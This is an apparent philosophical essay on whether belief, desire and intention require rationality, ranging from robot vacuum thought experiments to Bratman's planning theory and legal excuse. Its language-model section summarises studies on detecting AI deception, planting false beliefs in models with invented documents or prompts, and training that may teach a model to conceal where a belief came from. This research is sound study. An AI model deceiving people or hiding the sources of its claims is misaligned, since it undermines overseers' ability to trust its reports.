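His main example is the InStance test, which Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, iCub is playing cards. When its opponent looks away, iCub leans towards the opponent's cards and then sits back. Participants move a slider between a mental description, that iCub was trying to cheat, and a mechanical one, that it was unbalanced for a moment. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores indicate a stronger preference for the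 mental descriptions.

A participant who says that iCub was trying to cheat explains its movement as a sensible way to get what it wanted. But the participant is judging one movement that somebody else has already described, so we can't tell whether they would expect iCub to use what it saw, or to stop when the opponent looks back. Datteri adds that some of the supposedly mechanical descriptions may also be mental. Saying that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements" arguably implies that something inside it represents her hand.

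He explains what is missing with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen. An observer might suppose that it believes its battery is low, believes that the docking station is in the kitchen, and wants to recharge. To predict what it will do next, she also needs a rule that connects these states to its behaviour. She could use Dennett's:

- The cleaner does whatever is most rational, given its beliefs and desires.

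Or she could use a rule that doesn't mention rationality:

- If the cleaner wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room.

An observer using either rule will predict that the cleaner will head for the kitchen. Turning that way is sensible, but an observer using the second rule doesn't have to know or care that it is. Datteri also considers rules for how the cleaner forms beliefs. Under a valid rule, the cleaner concludes from "today is Friday" and "if today is Friday, it is laundry day" that it is laundry day. Under an invalid rule, it concludes from "it is laundry day" and "if today is Friday, it is laundry day" that today is Friday. Suppose the household also does laundry on Tuesdays. An observer who knows the cleaner follows the invalid rule can predict that every Tuesday it will think it is Friday. She makes this accurate prediction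 by attributing beliefs to the cleaner and expecting it to reason badly.

Dennett could answer that such rules apply only to the cases they specify. If someone shuts the kitchen door, the rule about turning towards a room is no help in predicting what the cleaner will do, whereas an observer who assumes that it is rational will expect it to look for another way in. That assumption is an advantage when a robot is well designed. But many people would expect a cheap vacuum cleaner to bump into the door until its battery ran out, and they might still say that it wanted to get into the kitchen.

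Datteri calls this way of thinking a *mentalistic design stance*. The observer attributes states with content, as in the intentional stance, but expects them to interact mechanically, like the parts of a designed system. Sloman took much the same view of minds in general. Datteri suggests that ordinary people may take this stance towards robots, which they know to be machines but often describe as having goals. He proposes testing this with experiments adapted from the study of the jumping circle.

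One version might use a vacuum cleaner that goes round a sofa to reach its docking station. After participants have watched this a few times, the experimenter removes the sofa and asks them to draw the cleaner's next path, and to say what the cleaner wants and whether it knows that the sofa has gone. The last question matters because a cleaner that believed the sofa was still there would be rational to go round it. A participant who says that the cleaner wants to recharge and knows the way is clear, but still draws the old curved path, has attributed a belief and a desire without expecting efficient action.

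The participant might have still treated the cleaner as rational by supposing that it also likes the curved path, much as an observer of Datteri's cleaner could explain a wrong turn by imagining a better docking station in the dining room. To test this, the experimenter could add that the battery now has only enough charge for the straight path. A participant who thinks the cleaner merely likes the curve should then expect it to go straight, while one who thinks it follows a fixed rule should expect it to start around the absent sofa and stop halfway.

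## Whether language models have beliefs and desires

We can find out why Datteri's vacuum cleaner turned towards the kitchen by reading its program. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to explain. Developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. This training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, with no labelled stored map or list of goals among them. But researchers can read and change all of these numbers, which nobody can do with a brain, so they can study a model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

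The intentional stance and the design stance can lead to different conclusions about whether a model believes something. A model may defend a claim throughout one conversation and deny it in the next. Attributing the belief to the model then predicts what it says in the first conversation but not in the second, although its weights are the same in both.

### Beliefs that last for one conversation

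Whether an AI is trying to deceive someone depends on what it believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) judged an AI's beliefs and desires by Dennett's criterion of how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. They found the stance easy enough to use in everyday work. For example, a programmer may say that a chatbot is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool, and fix the problem by telling it which one he is using. But they argued that language models are often harder to interpret than people or animals.

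A model's apparent beliefs change with the prompt, the text a user or developer gives it. When Smith and his colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese rival, they found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

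In another test, Gemini played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, and its reply included stage directions about the agent's rigid posture. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always ended such performances. Gemini may not have been lying, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying.

It is hard to work out what a language model believes from what it does, because nobody knows what it wants, if it wants anything. Animals mostly want food, safety and mates, so we can work out their beliefs from their behavior. With a language model, we are like someone who sees a man standing under a tree in the rain but can't tell whether he believes it will keep him dry, because they don't know whether he minds getting wet.

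We often catch people lying because their actions contradict their words, but chatbots mostly produce words. Smith and colleagues suggested studying models that also act, for example by writing and running software.

A follower of Dennett could say that the Qwen prompt creates a new believer, which lasts as long as the conversation. Predictions based on this description are accurate for that conversation, but they don't help the next user. Alternatively, Gemini may have believed all along that it was Gemini, and treated "You are Qwen" as a stricter instruction than "Pretend you are Qwen". The two descriptions predict much the same conversation. To choose between them, Sloman would ask whether the prompt changed the state that carries information about Gemini's identity, or only stopped that state from affecting its answers.

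### Do a model's choices amount to desires?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for desires by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. More capable models had fewer cycles, and the researchers concluded that models develop value systems as they grow.

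But a set of scores can fit the choices someone has already made without predicting new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore varied the outcomes. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make a seven-rung ladder. To invent an example, a ladder might run from a country that bans all criticism of its government to one that bans none. They compared every rung with the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers freer countries should choose each rung at least as often as the one below it.

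When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the rungs with other statements, the results rose or stayed level at every step for only 59.5% of the ladders. Larger models weren't reliably better. The small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41% without time to reason before answering. With time to reason, they scored 58%, 74% and 59%.

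This test is very strict, since a single small dip makes a ladder fail. If each of the six steps had a 92% chance of not dipping, about 61% of ladders would pass. So the results are compatible with preferences that usually change in the expected direction, but they count against the claim that larger models are more coherent.

Incoherence alone would not show that models have no desires. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' judgements depend on how you ask the question, and adds that people are inconsistent too. The gamblers Lichtenstein and Slovic studied still wanted to win even though they reversed their preferences.

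A more serious problem is that a model's preferences may not affect anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes by the preferences of each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the models' further choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low for that model. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome a win would fund.

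| What differed between the two entries | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better, since they did when asked to. But the chance of getting an outcome they had chosen made no detectable difference to their writing. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, in which case a person wouldn't have tried harder either. They didn't ignore the sponsor, though, since their work was worse when the cause was harmful. Training them not to help with harmful projects may have caused this.

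Someone taking the intentional stance would predict that an agent that wanted the high-ranked outcome, and believed that good work would bring it about, would do better work. That prediction failed. On Sloman's account, a desire-like state leads a system to alter the world. Whatever produces these rankings leads a model to choose between two options when asked, but so far there is little evidence that it does more.

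### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Researchers often train a *probe*, a small program that uses a language model's internal activity to classify the sentence the model is processing as true or false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why a successful probe may not have found a belief. In earlier work, they tested probes that had been right more than 80% of the time about sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The probes had apparently detected a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

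Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about questions to which the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic or the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- *Uniformity*: it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
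- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in producing its answers.

Only coherence is clearly a condition of rationality. A rational agent with misleading evidence would fail the accuracy condition. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but thought truth was easier to test and better explained why models succeed. Uniformity is about the model's design and how easily we can read it. There is already some evidence against uniformity, because other researchers found that a model seemed to encode truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities.

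The standard of use is harder to classify. A researcher can test for use by reversing a supposed truth signal and seeing whether the model's answers get worse. If you reverse the signal for "umbrellas keep people dry", for example, the model might recommend going out in the rain with a newspaper. This test works for a model that uses its beliefs sensibly. But the robot with a misplaced minus sign in its steering code hits more obstacles when its map is accurate, so it would fail a test based on success. You could still discover that it uses the map by changing the map and seeing where the robot goes. The standard of use therefore requires a causal connection, and only the usual test for that connection presupposes rationality.

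In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposed a more ambitious project, a "thought log" that would list a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. During a chess game, it might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log would need to record whole propositions rather than just active concepts, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* appear in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". It would also need to show whether the model believes a proposition or has it as a goal.

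Chalmers's interpreter would start from the model's computations and relevant facts about its surroundings, whereas Davidson's had to work from behaviour. One of Chalmers's examples is a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity so that a black piece on one square was encoded as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence of a belief-like state, since researchers could both read the state and alter it to change the network's moves. But training a probe requires examples where the right answer is known, which makes goals much harder to find.

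Chalmers thought that believing and desiring plausibly require some version of the rule that agents do what they believe will get them what they want. This gives rationality a mild constitutive role, which fits a method that looks mainly at internal states. He also allowed for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. These are close to Sloman's belief-like and desire-like states.

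### Planting a false belief

If researchers can give a model a false belief, they know in advance what to look for. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to plant 24 false facts, some plausible and others absurd, one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods: stating the false fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the parts of the model that seemed to store the true fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the false fact were true.

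One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers checked whether the model relied on it without anyone mentioning it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the model that its training had included a falsehood, and they had another model argue with it. They used probes to test whether the model's internal activity represented the falsehood as true.

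Editing worked poorly. Prompted models used the false facts but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept them, and some tried to persuade their opponents. Training was less reliable for the absurd facts. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

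It is hard to say what this model believes about gravity. Dennett could say that there is no precise fact about what it believes, as he did about self-deception. Newell might say that the model knows the true law but can't always access it. On Sloman's view, one state may guide the model's calculations while another guides its criticism, but the experiment didn't trace either state.

The internal evidence was also mixed. Ordinary probes classified many falsehoods introduced by prompting as true, although the models soon abandoned those falsehoods. Using a stricter probe for any difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge, the researchers could detect most of the falsehoods planted through documents, but not the most plausible ones. They warned that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief, since the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

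In the debate test, Slocum and his colleagues counted resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief, but Helton thinks believers must be able to change their minds when they have good contrary evidence. The two views are compatible if the model could have changed its mind but found the argument unconvincing. It might have had some reason to be unconvinced, since it had been trained on 40,000 documents supporting one side.

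Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to make a model believe false facts without training a new model for each one. They trained one small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked section of the prompt. They then put new falsehoods in that section, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and gave the model tasks such as writing a travel itinerary. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

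The trained model was less resistant to challenge than models trained on a single fact. But its internal activity rarely pointed to words such as "false" or "wrong", and did so less often than the original model's did for the same falsehoods. Additional training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the rate further. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledged that this training may have taught the model to hide where it got the fact without making it believe the fact any more strongly. Behaviour alone couldn't show whether this had happened, and they had trained the model directly on their main behavioural measure.

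### Which theories count them in

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, asked what philosophers' theories of belief and desire imply about *language agents*. These are programs that store observations, goals and plans as sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

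| Theory | What it takes to have a belief or desire | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act and think in the right ways | Yes |
| Interpretationism, including Dennett's and Davidson's views | Behaviour that makes sense as rational | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The right tendencies, including tendencies to have conscious experiences | Only as borderline cases, unless they are conscious |
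| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when what you desire seems to be true | They have no desires, unless they can be conscious |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered theories that require inner representations, and concluded that almost all the theories they surveyed allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Their argument is stronger for these agents than for a chatbot on its own, because the agents store goals that last from one day to the next. The agents also differ from Block's conversation machine, because changing one stored sentence can affect many of their later actions.

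In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that it can be useful to describe an AI *as if* it had goals, but deny that this shows it has any. In the 1960s, people credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding and empathy because of a few superficial cues. Some philosophers think language models are different because they still give this impression after long conversations. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance may only strengthen the same illusion.

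This is a good objection to inferring beliefs from fluent conversation. It is less effective against Dennett, whose criterion is successful prediction. ELIZA impressed its users, but crediting it with beliefs would have done little to help them predict its next reply. Crediting the agent in Smallville with the goal of holding a party helps you predict whom it will visit and what it will ask them. Someone who rejects Dennett's criterion can look instead at the agent's design, where the goal is a stored sentence that the program uses to make its plans.

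## What becomes of the concepts of belief, desire and intention

A programmer can call the sentence stored in the Smallville agent its goal, whether or not the agent pursues it sensibly. If we can use "belief", "desire" and "intention" in the same way, rationality isn't part of what these words mean. Philosophers disagree about what should then happen to the everyday concepts. Jerry Fodor would keep them as they are, Dennett would keep them as idealised tools, and Sloman would revise them as we learn more about how minds work. Paul Churchland would drop them, and in 1983 Stich thought scientists might have to do the same.

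### Keeping the concepts or dropping them

Fodor's best argument was that the concepts successfully predict what people do. If a colleague tells you that she will be at the station at three on Tuesday, you can be fairly sure she will be there, though no neuroscientist could have predicted it from her brain. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that such predictions succeed because people really have inner states with contents, and these states cause actions much as common sense supposes. He thought the states were sentences in a "language of thought", which the brain processes as a computer processes symbols.

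In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues that everyday psychology is neutral about how the brain thinks. We count someone as a thinker if she seems to weigh her options and solve problems, whatever mechanism she uses. If Bogdan is right, successful predictions support the everyday concepts but not a language of thought.

Churchland argued in 1981 that folk psychology is a theory, and that it is a poor one. He said it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how people learn to catch a ball, and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscientists to conclude that beliefs don't exist, just as chemists eventually concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. Philosophers call this view *eliminativism*, and Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) wrote in *What is Folk Psychology?* that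 it had been a major focus of the philosophy of mind for two decades.

Stich's case was more specific. He held that common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and effects. For example, Alice may believe that she can read her email at her office and that she can see her assistant there, but go today because of only one of these beliefs. In 1990 Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon described a small neural network that had learned to classify sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The information was spread across the whole network, so they could find no separate part that was the belief about dogs. They argued that if human memory works like that, there are no beliefs.

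Bogdan responds with a dilemma. If common sense requires only that something in the brain make beliefs behave as separate states, a network might meet that requirement. If it requires sentence-like parts, a network might lack them, but nobody has shown that common sense requires them. Work on the Othello network also shows that researchers can sometimes read and change one piece of information in a network.

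Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, beliefs may still exist. Ancient astronomers thought the stars were fixed to a rotating sphere, and we say that they were wrong about stars, not that there are no stars. By the 1990s, Stich himself no longer thought that eliminativism would follow if folk psychology were false.

Dennett's position has the advantage of surviving almost anything brain scientists might discover, since you could still predict that your colleague would be at the station. But an idealised tool is less helpful when she doesn't turn up and you want to know whether she forgot, changed her mind or never meant to come. Physicists who ignore friction can add it back when it matters. Dennett accounted for human failings by moving to the design stance, where he thought descriptions in terms of belief stop being precise.

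### Two projects for understanding the mind

Fodor and Churchland both assumed that folk psychology and cognitive science explain the same things. In 1995 Martin Pickering and Nick Chater denied this, and two years later they defended their view. Chater and Pickering, in *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind*, argue as follows:

1. Everyday explanations justify what people do. For example, a woman moves house because she thinks her street is dangerous and that she can afford a better one.
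2. These justifications rely on general knowledge, and any piece of it may turn out to matter. If you are locked out, it may matter that your neighbours are on holiday.
3. New information can overturn conclusions based on general knowledge, and nobody has found workable rules for such reasoning.
4. Computational explanations therefore succeed only for processes that don't use general knowledge.
5. So folk psychology and computational explanation never apply to the same process, and cognitive science isn't folk psychology made precise.

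Chater and Pickering thought the boundary often divides a single topic. In a 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, people received injections of adrenaline and then spent time with someone who acted either sullen or silly. Those who didn't know what the injection would do became unusually angry or giddy, while those who did know behaved normally. For Chater and Pickering, the bodily arousal has a causal explanation, but how people interpret it depends on everything they know.

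Morris and Richardson (1995), in *How not to demarcate cognitive science and folk psychology*, objected that Pickering and Chater had created the gap between the two rather than discovered it. Chater and Pickering replied that much of the dispute was about labels, and that the programs their critics cited all worked in closed domains like chess.

Language models have since made that reply out of date, because they can use general knowledge. If you ask one how to get into a locked house, it may well suggest trying a neighbour who has a spare key, then suggest something else if you add that the neighbour is away. Chater and Pickering could still say that nobody can *explain* most of these answers step by step, because nobody wrote the knowledge into the model. But that is a gap in present research, and their argument needed a limit that research couldn't remove.

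Chater later became an eliminativist of sorts. In a summary of his book *The Mind is Flat*, he calls talk of beliefs and desires "pure fiction" and says our brains invent it so fluently that we mistake it for reality. In *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, Collins quotes his comparison between the idea that inner beliefs guide us and a belief in guardian angels.

Experiments on "choice blindness" illustrate what he means. Researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most didn't notice, and many explained their choice by pointing to features of the face they had rejected. They seem to have invented those reasons on the spot. But they knew that they were looking at photographs and that someone had asked them a question, and the experiment gives no reason to think they invented that knowledge.

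Blackmore and Troscianko praised Chater's attack on hidden depths in a review called *Out with folk psychology, in with what?* In place of folk psychology, Chater proposes that the brain improvises by drawing on past improvisations, as a judge draws on earlier cases. But a brain that does this must store information and use it to guide what it does next, which is close to what Sloman meant by a belief-like state.

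### Mental words as names for clusters

In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) argued that many mental words express *cluster concepts*. Such a word covers a loose collection of capabilities, and there may be no fixed subset that something must have for the word to apply. He also thought that these words presuppose an architecture. For example, if you say that a name has slipped someone's mind, you assume that she can store a name without being able to retrieve it.

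Bogdan denies that everyday psychology makes assumptions about architecture, but he and Sloman disagree less than it seems. Bogdan mainly discusses whether the brain works with sentence-like symbols. A mind could store names and fail to retrieve them whether it used symbols or a network.

Sloman compared mental words with words for kinds of matter. People talked about carbon and water long before anyone knew what atoms were made of. Physicists' theories later explained what these substances were and introduced new distinctions, such as the one between isotopes, but nobody concluded that carbon didn't exist. Sloman expected a theory of the mind's architecture to refine our mental concepts in the same way. He thought we usually need the theory before we can give good definitions.

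He admitted that the comparison is only partial, because there is one physical world but many kinds of mind. A flea's awareness is very different from a chimpanzee's. So we may need several concepts of belief, for minds with different architectures, rather than one improved concept.

But chemists also abandoned some concepts, such as phlogiston, and Sloman can't promise that belief will turn out to be more like carbon. He is optimistic because our present concepts work well enough in conversation, an argument much like Fodor's. It suggests we are unlikely to abandon all of these concepts, but some everyday distinctions could still disappear.

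A follower of Dennett might ask what unites a cluster of capabilities. Those we associate with belief include gathering information, keeping it, drawing conclusions from it and acting on it, which sounds like a list of what a rational agent does. Sloman could agree and still deny that belief requires rationality, because someone can have all these capabilities and use each of them badly. He wrote that there is "no requirement of rationality", since a child who learns from experience can acquire false generalisations and harmful tastes.

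### Dividing belief

Sloman (2002), in *Architectures and the spaces they inhabit*, calls belief and intention cluster concepts. We can divide belief into kinds by how someone stores a piece of information, when she can retrieve it and what she can use it for.

Suppose a man moves his kitchen bin from the left of the sink to the right. For a week he keeps dropping teabags on the floor to the left, although he can tell you at once where the bin is. His answer draws on the new information, but his hand still follows the old habit. Once we know this, asking where he *really* believes the bin is seems unlikely to tell us anything more. Smith, in Cherniak's example of the match and the gasoline tank, had a different problem, because he didn't recall what he knew in time.

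Storing and retrieving information still isn't enough for belief. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, imagines someone who thinks there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. To predict that he will put out milk for them, you have to represent the fairies too, but you shouldn't put out milk yourself. Sloman calls such information "encapsulated", because your mind keeps it from its normal uses. People also need encapsulation to follow stories, compare plans and think about what might have happened. He believes in the fairies and you don't because you each use the information differently, and that difference depends on your designs, not on whether the belief is reasonable.

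### Dividing desire

A blog post, *affect drive and evaluation* (2007), argues that "desire" may conflate three things: the pleasure we take in something, the force that drives us to do it, and our judgement that it is good. These can occur separately. Someone who washes her hands thirty times a day may feel driven to do it while taking no pleasure in it and thinking it harmful. We can describe her exactly without deciding whether she "desires" to wash her hands.

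Sloman's approach adds questions about where a motive comes from and what can control it. Does it need planning to arise, or does it appear as soon as someone sees a tap? Can she stop it from interrupting her work? Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005), in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, claim that refining everyday concepts in this way makes them more useful to scientists and engineers.

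In a 2009 essay on what he called *architecture-based motivation*, Sloman suggested that evolution could give animals mechanisms that produce a new goal whenever the animal notices a certain kind of situation, without the animal expecting any benefit. For example, a toddler who sees a lid may simply acquire the goal of putting it on something. Natural selection may have kept this mechanism because children who have it learn things that prove useful years later, but the toddler doesn't know that. Sloman thus disagreed with the many psychologists and AI researchers who assume that motives always aim at some reward.

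If achieving any goal counts as a reward, including getting the lid on, then it is trivially true that all motives aim at rewards. The substantive question is whether the toddler's brain estimates how rewarding getting the lid on will be before it produces that goal. An engineer could answer the same question about a robot by removing the part that records rewards and checking whether new goals still appear.

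Dennett could add play to his list of basic desires and predict that the toddler will want to do something with the lid. That might work well, but he would have learned that toddlers want to play by watching them, not by asking what it would be rational for them to want.

### Intention as a commitment to a plan

Many philosophers once hoped to explain intention as a combination of belief and desire. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that it is a separate state, and that we need it because our time and attention are limited. If you want to spend Saturday in Leeds but also in London, you still have to weigh the two options. Once you intend to go to Leeds, you can treat the matter as settled. You start thinking about trains, and you turn down an invitation to lunch in London without comparing the two cities again.

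Bratman proposed two main norms for intentions. *Consistency* requires that you be able to carry out all your plans together if your beliefs are true. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way, since there is nothing wrong with wanting to be in two cities on the same day. *Means-end coherence* requires you to work out how to achieve what you intend in time to do it. Intentions should also be fairly stable, because a plan that you reconsider every few minutes saves you no effort.

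Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff used these ideas in *belief-desire-intention* programs, which they developed in Australia in the 1990s, partly from an earlier system that Georgeff had helped to build. A typical program repeats a cycle:

1. It updates its stored beliefs when something happens.
2. It searches a library for plans that suit the new event and its beliefs.
3. It adopts one of them as an intention.
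4. It carries out the next step of one of its intentions.
5. It drops any intentions it has achieved or has reason to abandon.

How readily it drops them is up to the programmer. Suppose that Nadia is driving to her sister's house for dinner and plans to cross the river by the bridge. On the way, the radio announces that the bridge is closed. Rao and Georgeff described three kinds of commitment, which would have different effects:

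| Commitment | The agent drops an intention when | What Nadia would do |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Drive to the closed bridge |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or can't | Take the tunnel, even if her sister has cancelled dinner |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Turn back if her sister cancels |

Nadia hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, believes it and drives there anyway. At the barrier she groans and says that she *knew* it was closed. Her behavior can be explained simply: she kept her intention too long because the news didn't prompt her to reconsider it. We could try to make her rational by supposing that she didn't believe the radio or secretly wanted to see the river, but neither idea explains why she groaned.

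Her reluctance to reconsider is usually sensible. Suppose she passes 20 junctions and needs two minutes to rethink the route at each one. Suppose also that the bridge is closed one evening in 20, which delays her by an hour. Rethinking at every junction would take 40 minutes an evening, to avoid an average delay of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested a similar trade-off with simulated robots that had to reach targets before the targets disappeared. Robots that rarely reconsidered did better when their world changed slowly, and robots that reconsidered more often did better when it changed quickly.

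### Do the norms define intention?

Nadia broke a norm of good planning, but she still had an intention, which explains why she was in the lane for the bridge. Someone who forgets her diary and arranges to be in Leeds and London at the same time also breaks a norm of good planning. She still intends to make both trips, since she buys both tickets and turns down other invitations for each.

Suppose a man says he intends to learn Greek, but he never looks for a class or a book, and he fills every free evening with other things without noticing any conflict. If this goes on long enough, we will say he only wishes he knew Greek. So an intention seems to need some tendency to guide planning and rule out alternatives. This makes the case for a weak constitutive claim about as strong for intention as for belief. The full norms describe how a planner should behave, and Bratman defended them largely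 by arguing that following them helps limited agents get what they want.

Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, have argued that if you intend to do something, you believe you will do it. The demand for consistent intentions would then come from the demand for consistent beliefs. Bratman's counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doesn't believe he will, because he knows he tends to ride straight past when his mind wanders.

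Rao and Georgeff's formal logic of belief, desire and intention describes an ideal, since it assumes logical closure. The programs they designed only store lists of simple facts, and many later programs of this kind don't check whether a new plan conflicts with an old one. When two plans clash, a programmer still takes the program to have intentions and looks for the conflict between them.

### Blame and excuse

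Sloman pointed out that scientists, philosophers and lawyers may need to draw the boundaries of a concept in different places. Suppose two landlords each receive a report that a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. The first forgets the report, while the second remembers it and decides to take the risk. Later, a tenant falls ill. If belief only requires stored information, both landlords believed at that time that the boiler was dangerous, but if it requires having the information in mind, only the second did. English criminal courts generally call someone reckless only if he was aware of the risk, so this difference could decide whether the first landlord is guilty of a crime. A psychologist studying memory might have no reason to draw the boundary of belief there.

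Bratman described two bomber pilots who both expect to kill the children in a school, but only one of them intends to. He wants to terrify the population, and killing the children is his means of doing it. The other is attacking the weapons factory next door. If the children leave before the raid, the first pilot has to change his plan and the second doesn't. Many people think the first pilot's act is worse. Both pilots could be equally rational, so the difference between them lies in what their plans contain.

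Irrationality can be an excuse. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot the prime minister's secretary, and a jury acquitted him as insane. English judges then advised that someone whose only disorder was a particular delusion should be judged as if the delusion were true. A man who kills because he wrongly thinks someone is about to murder him would have an excuse, but one who kills in revenge for an imaginary insult would not. To apply this rule, a court has to decide what the deluded man believed. If his irrationality meant that he had no beliefs about his victim, the court couldn't tell the two cases apart. An eliminativist who wanted to keep the distinction would have to find another difference between the two men's brains and explain why it should matter to a jury.
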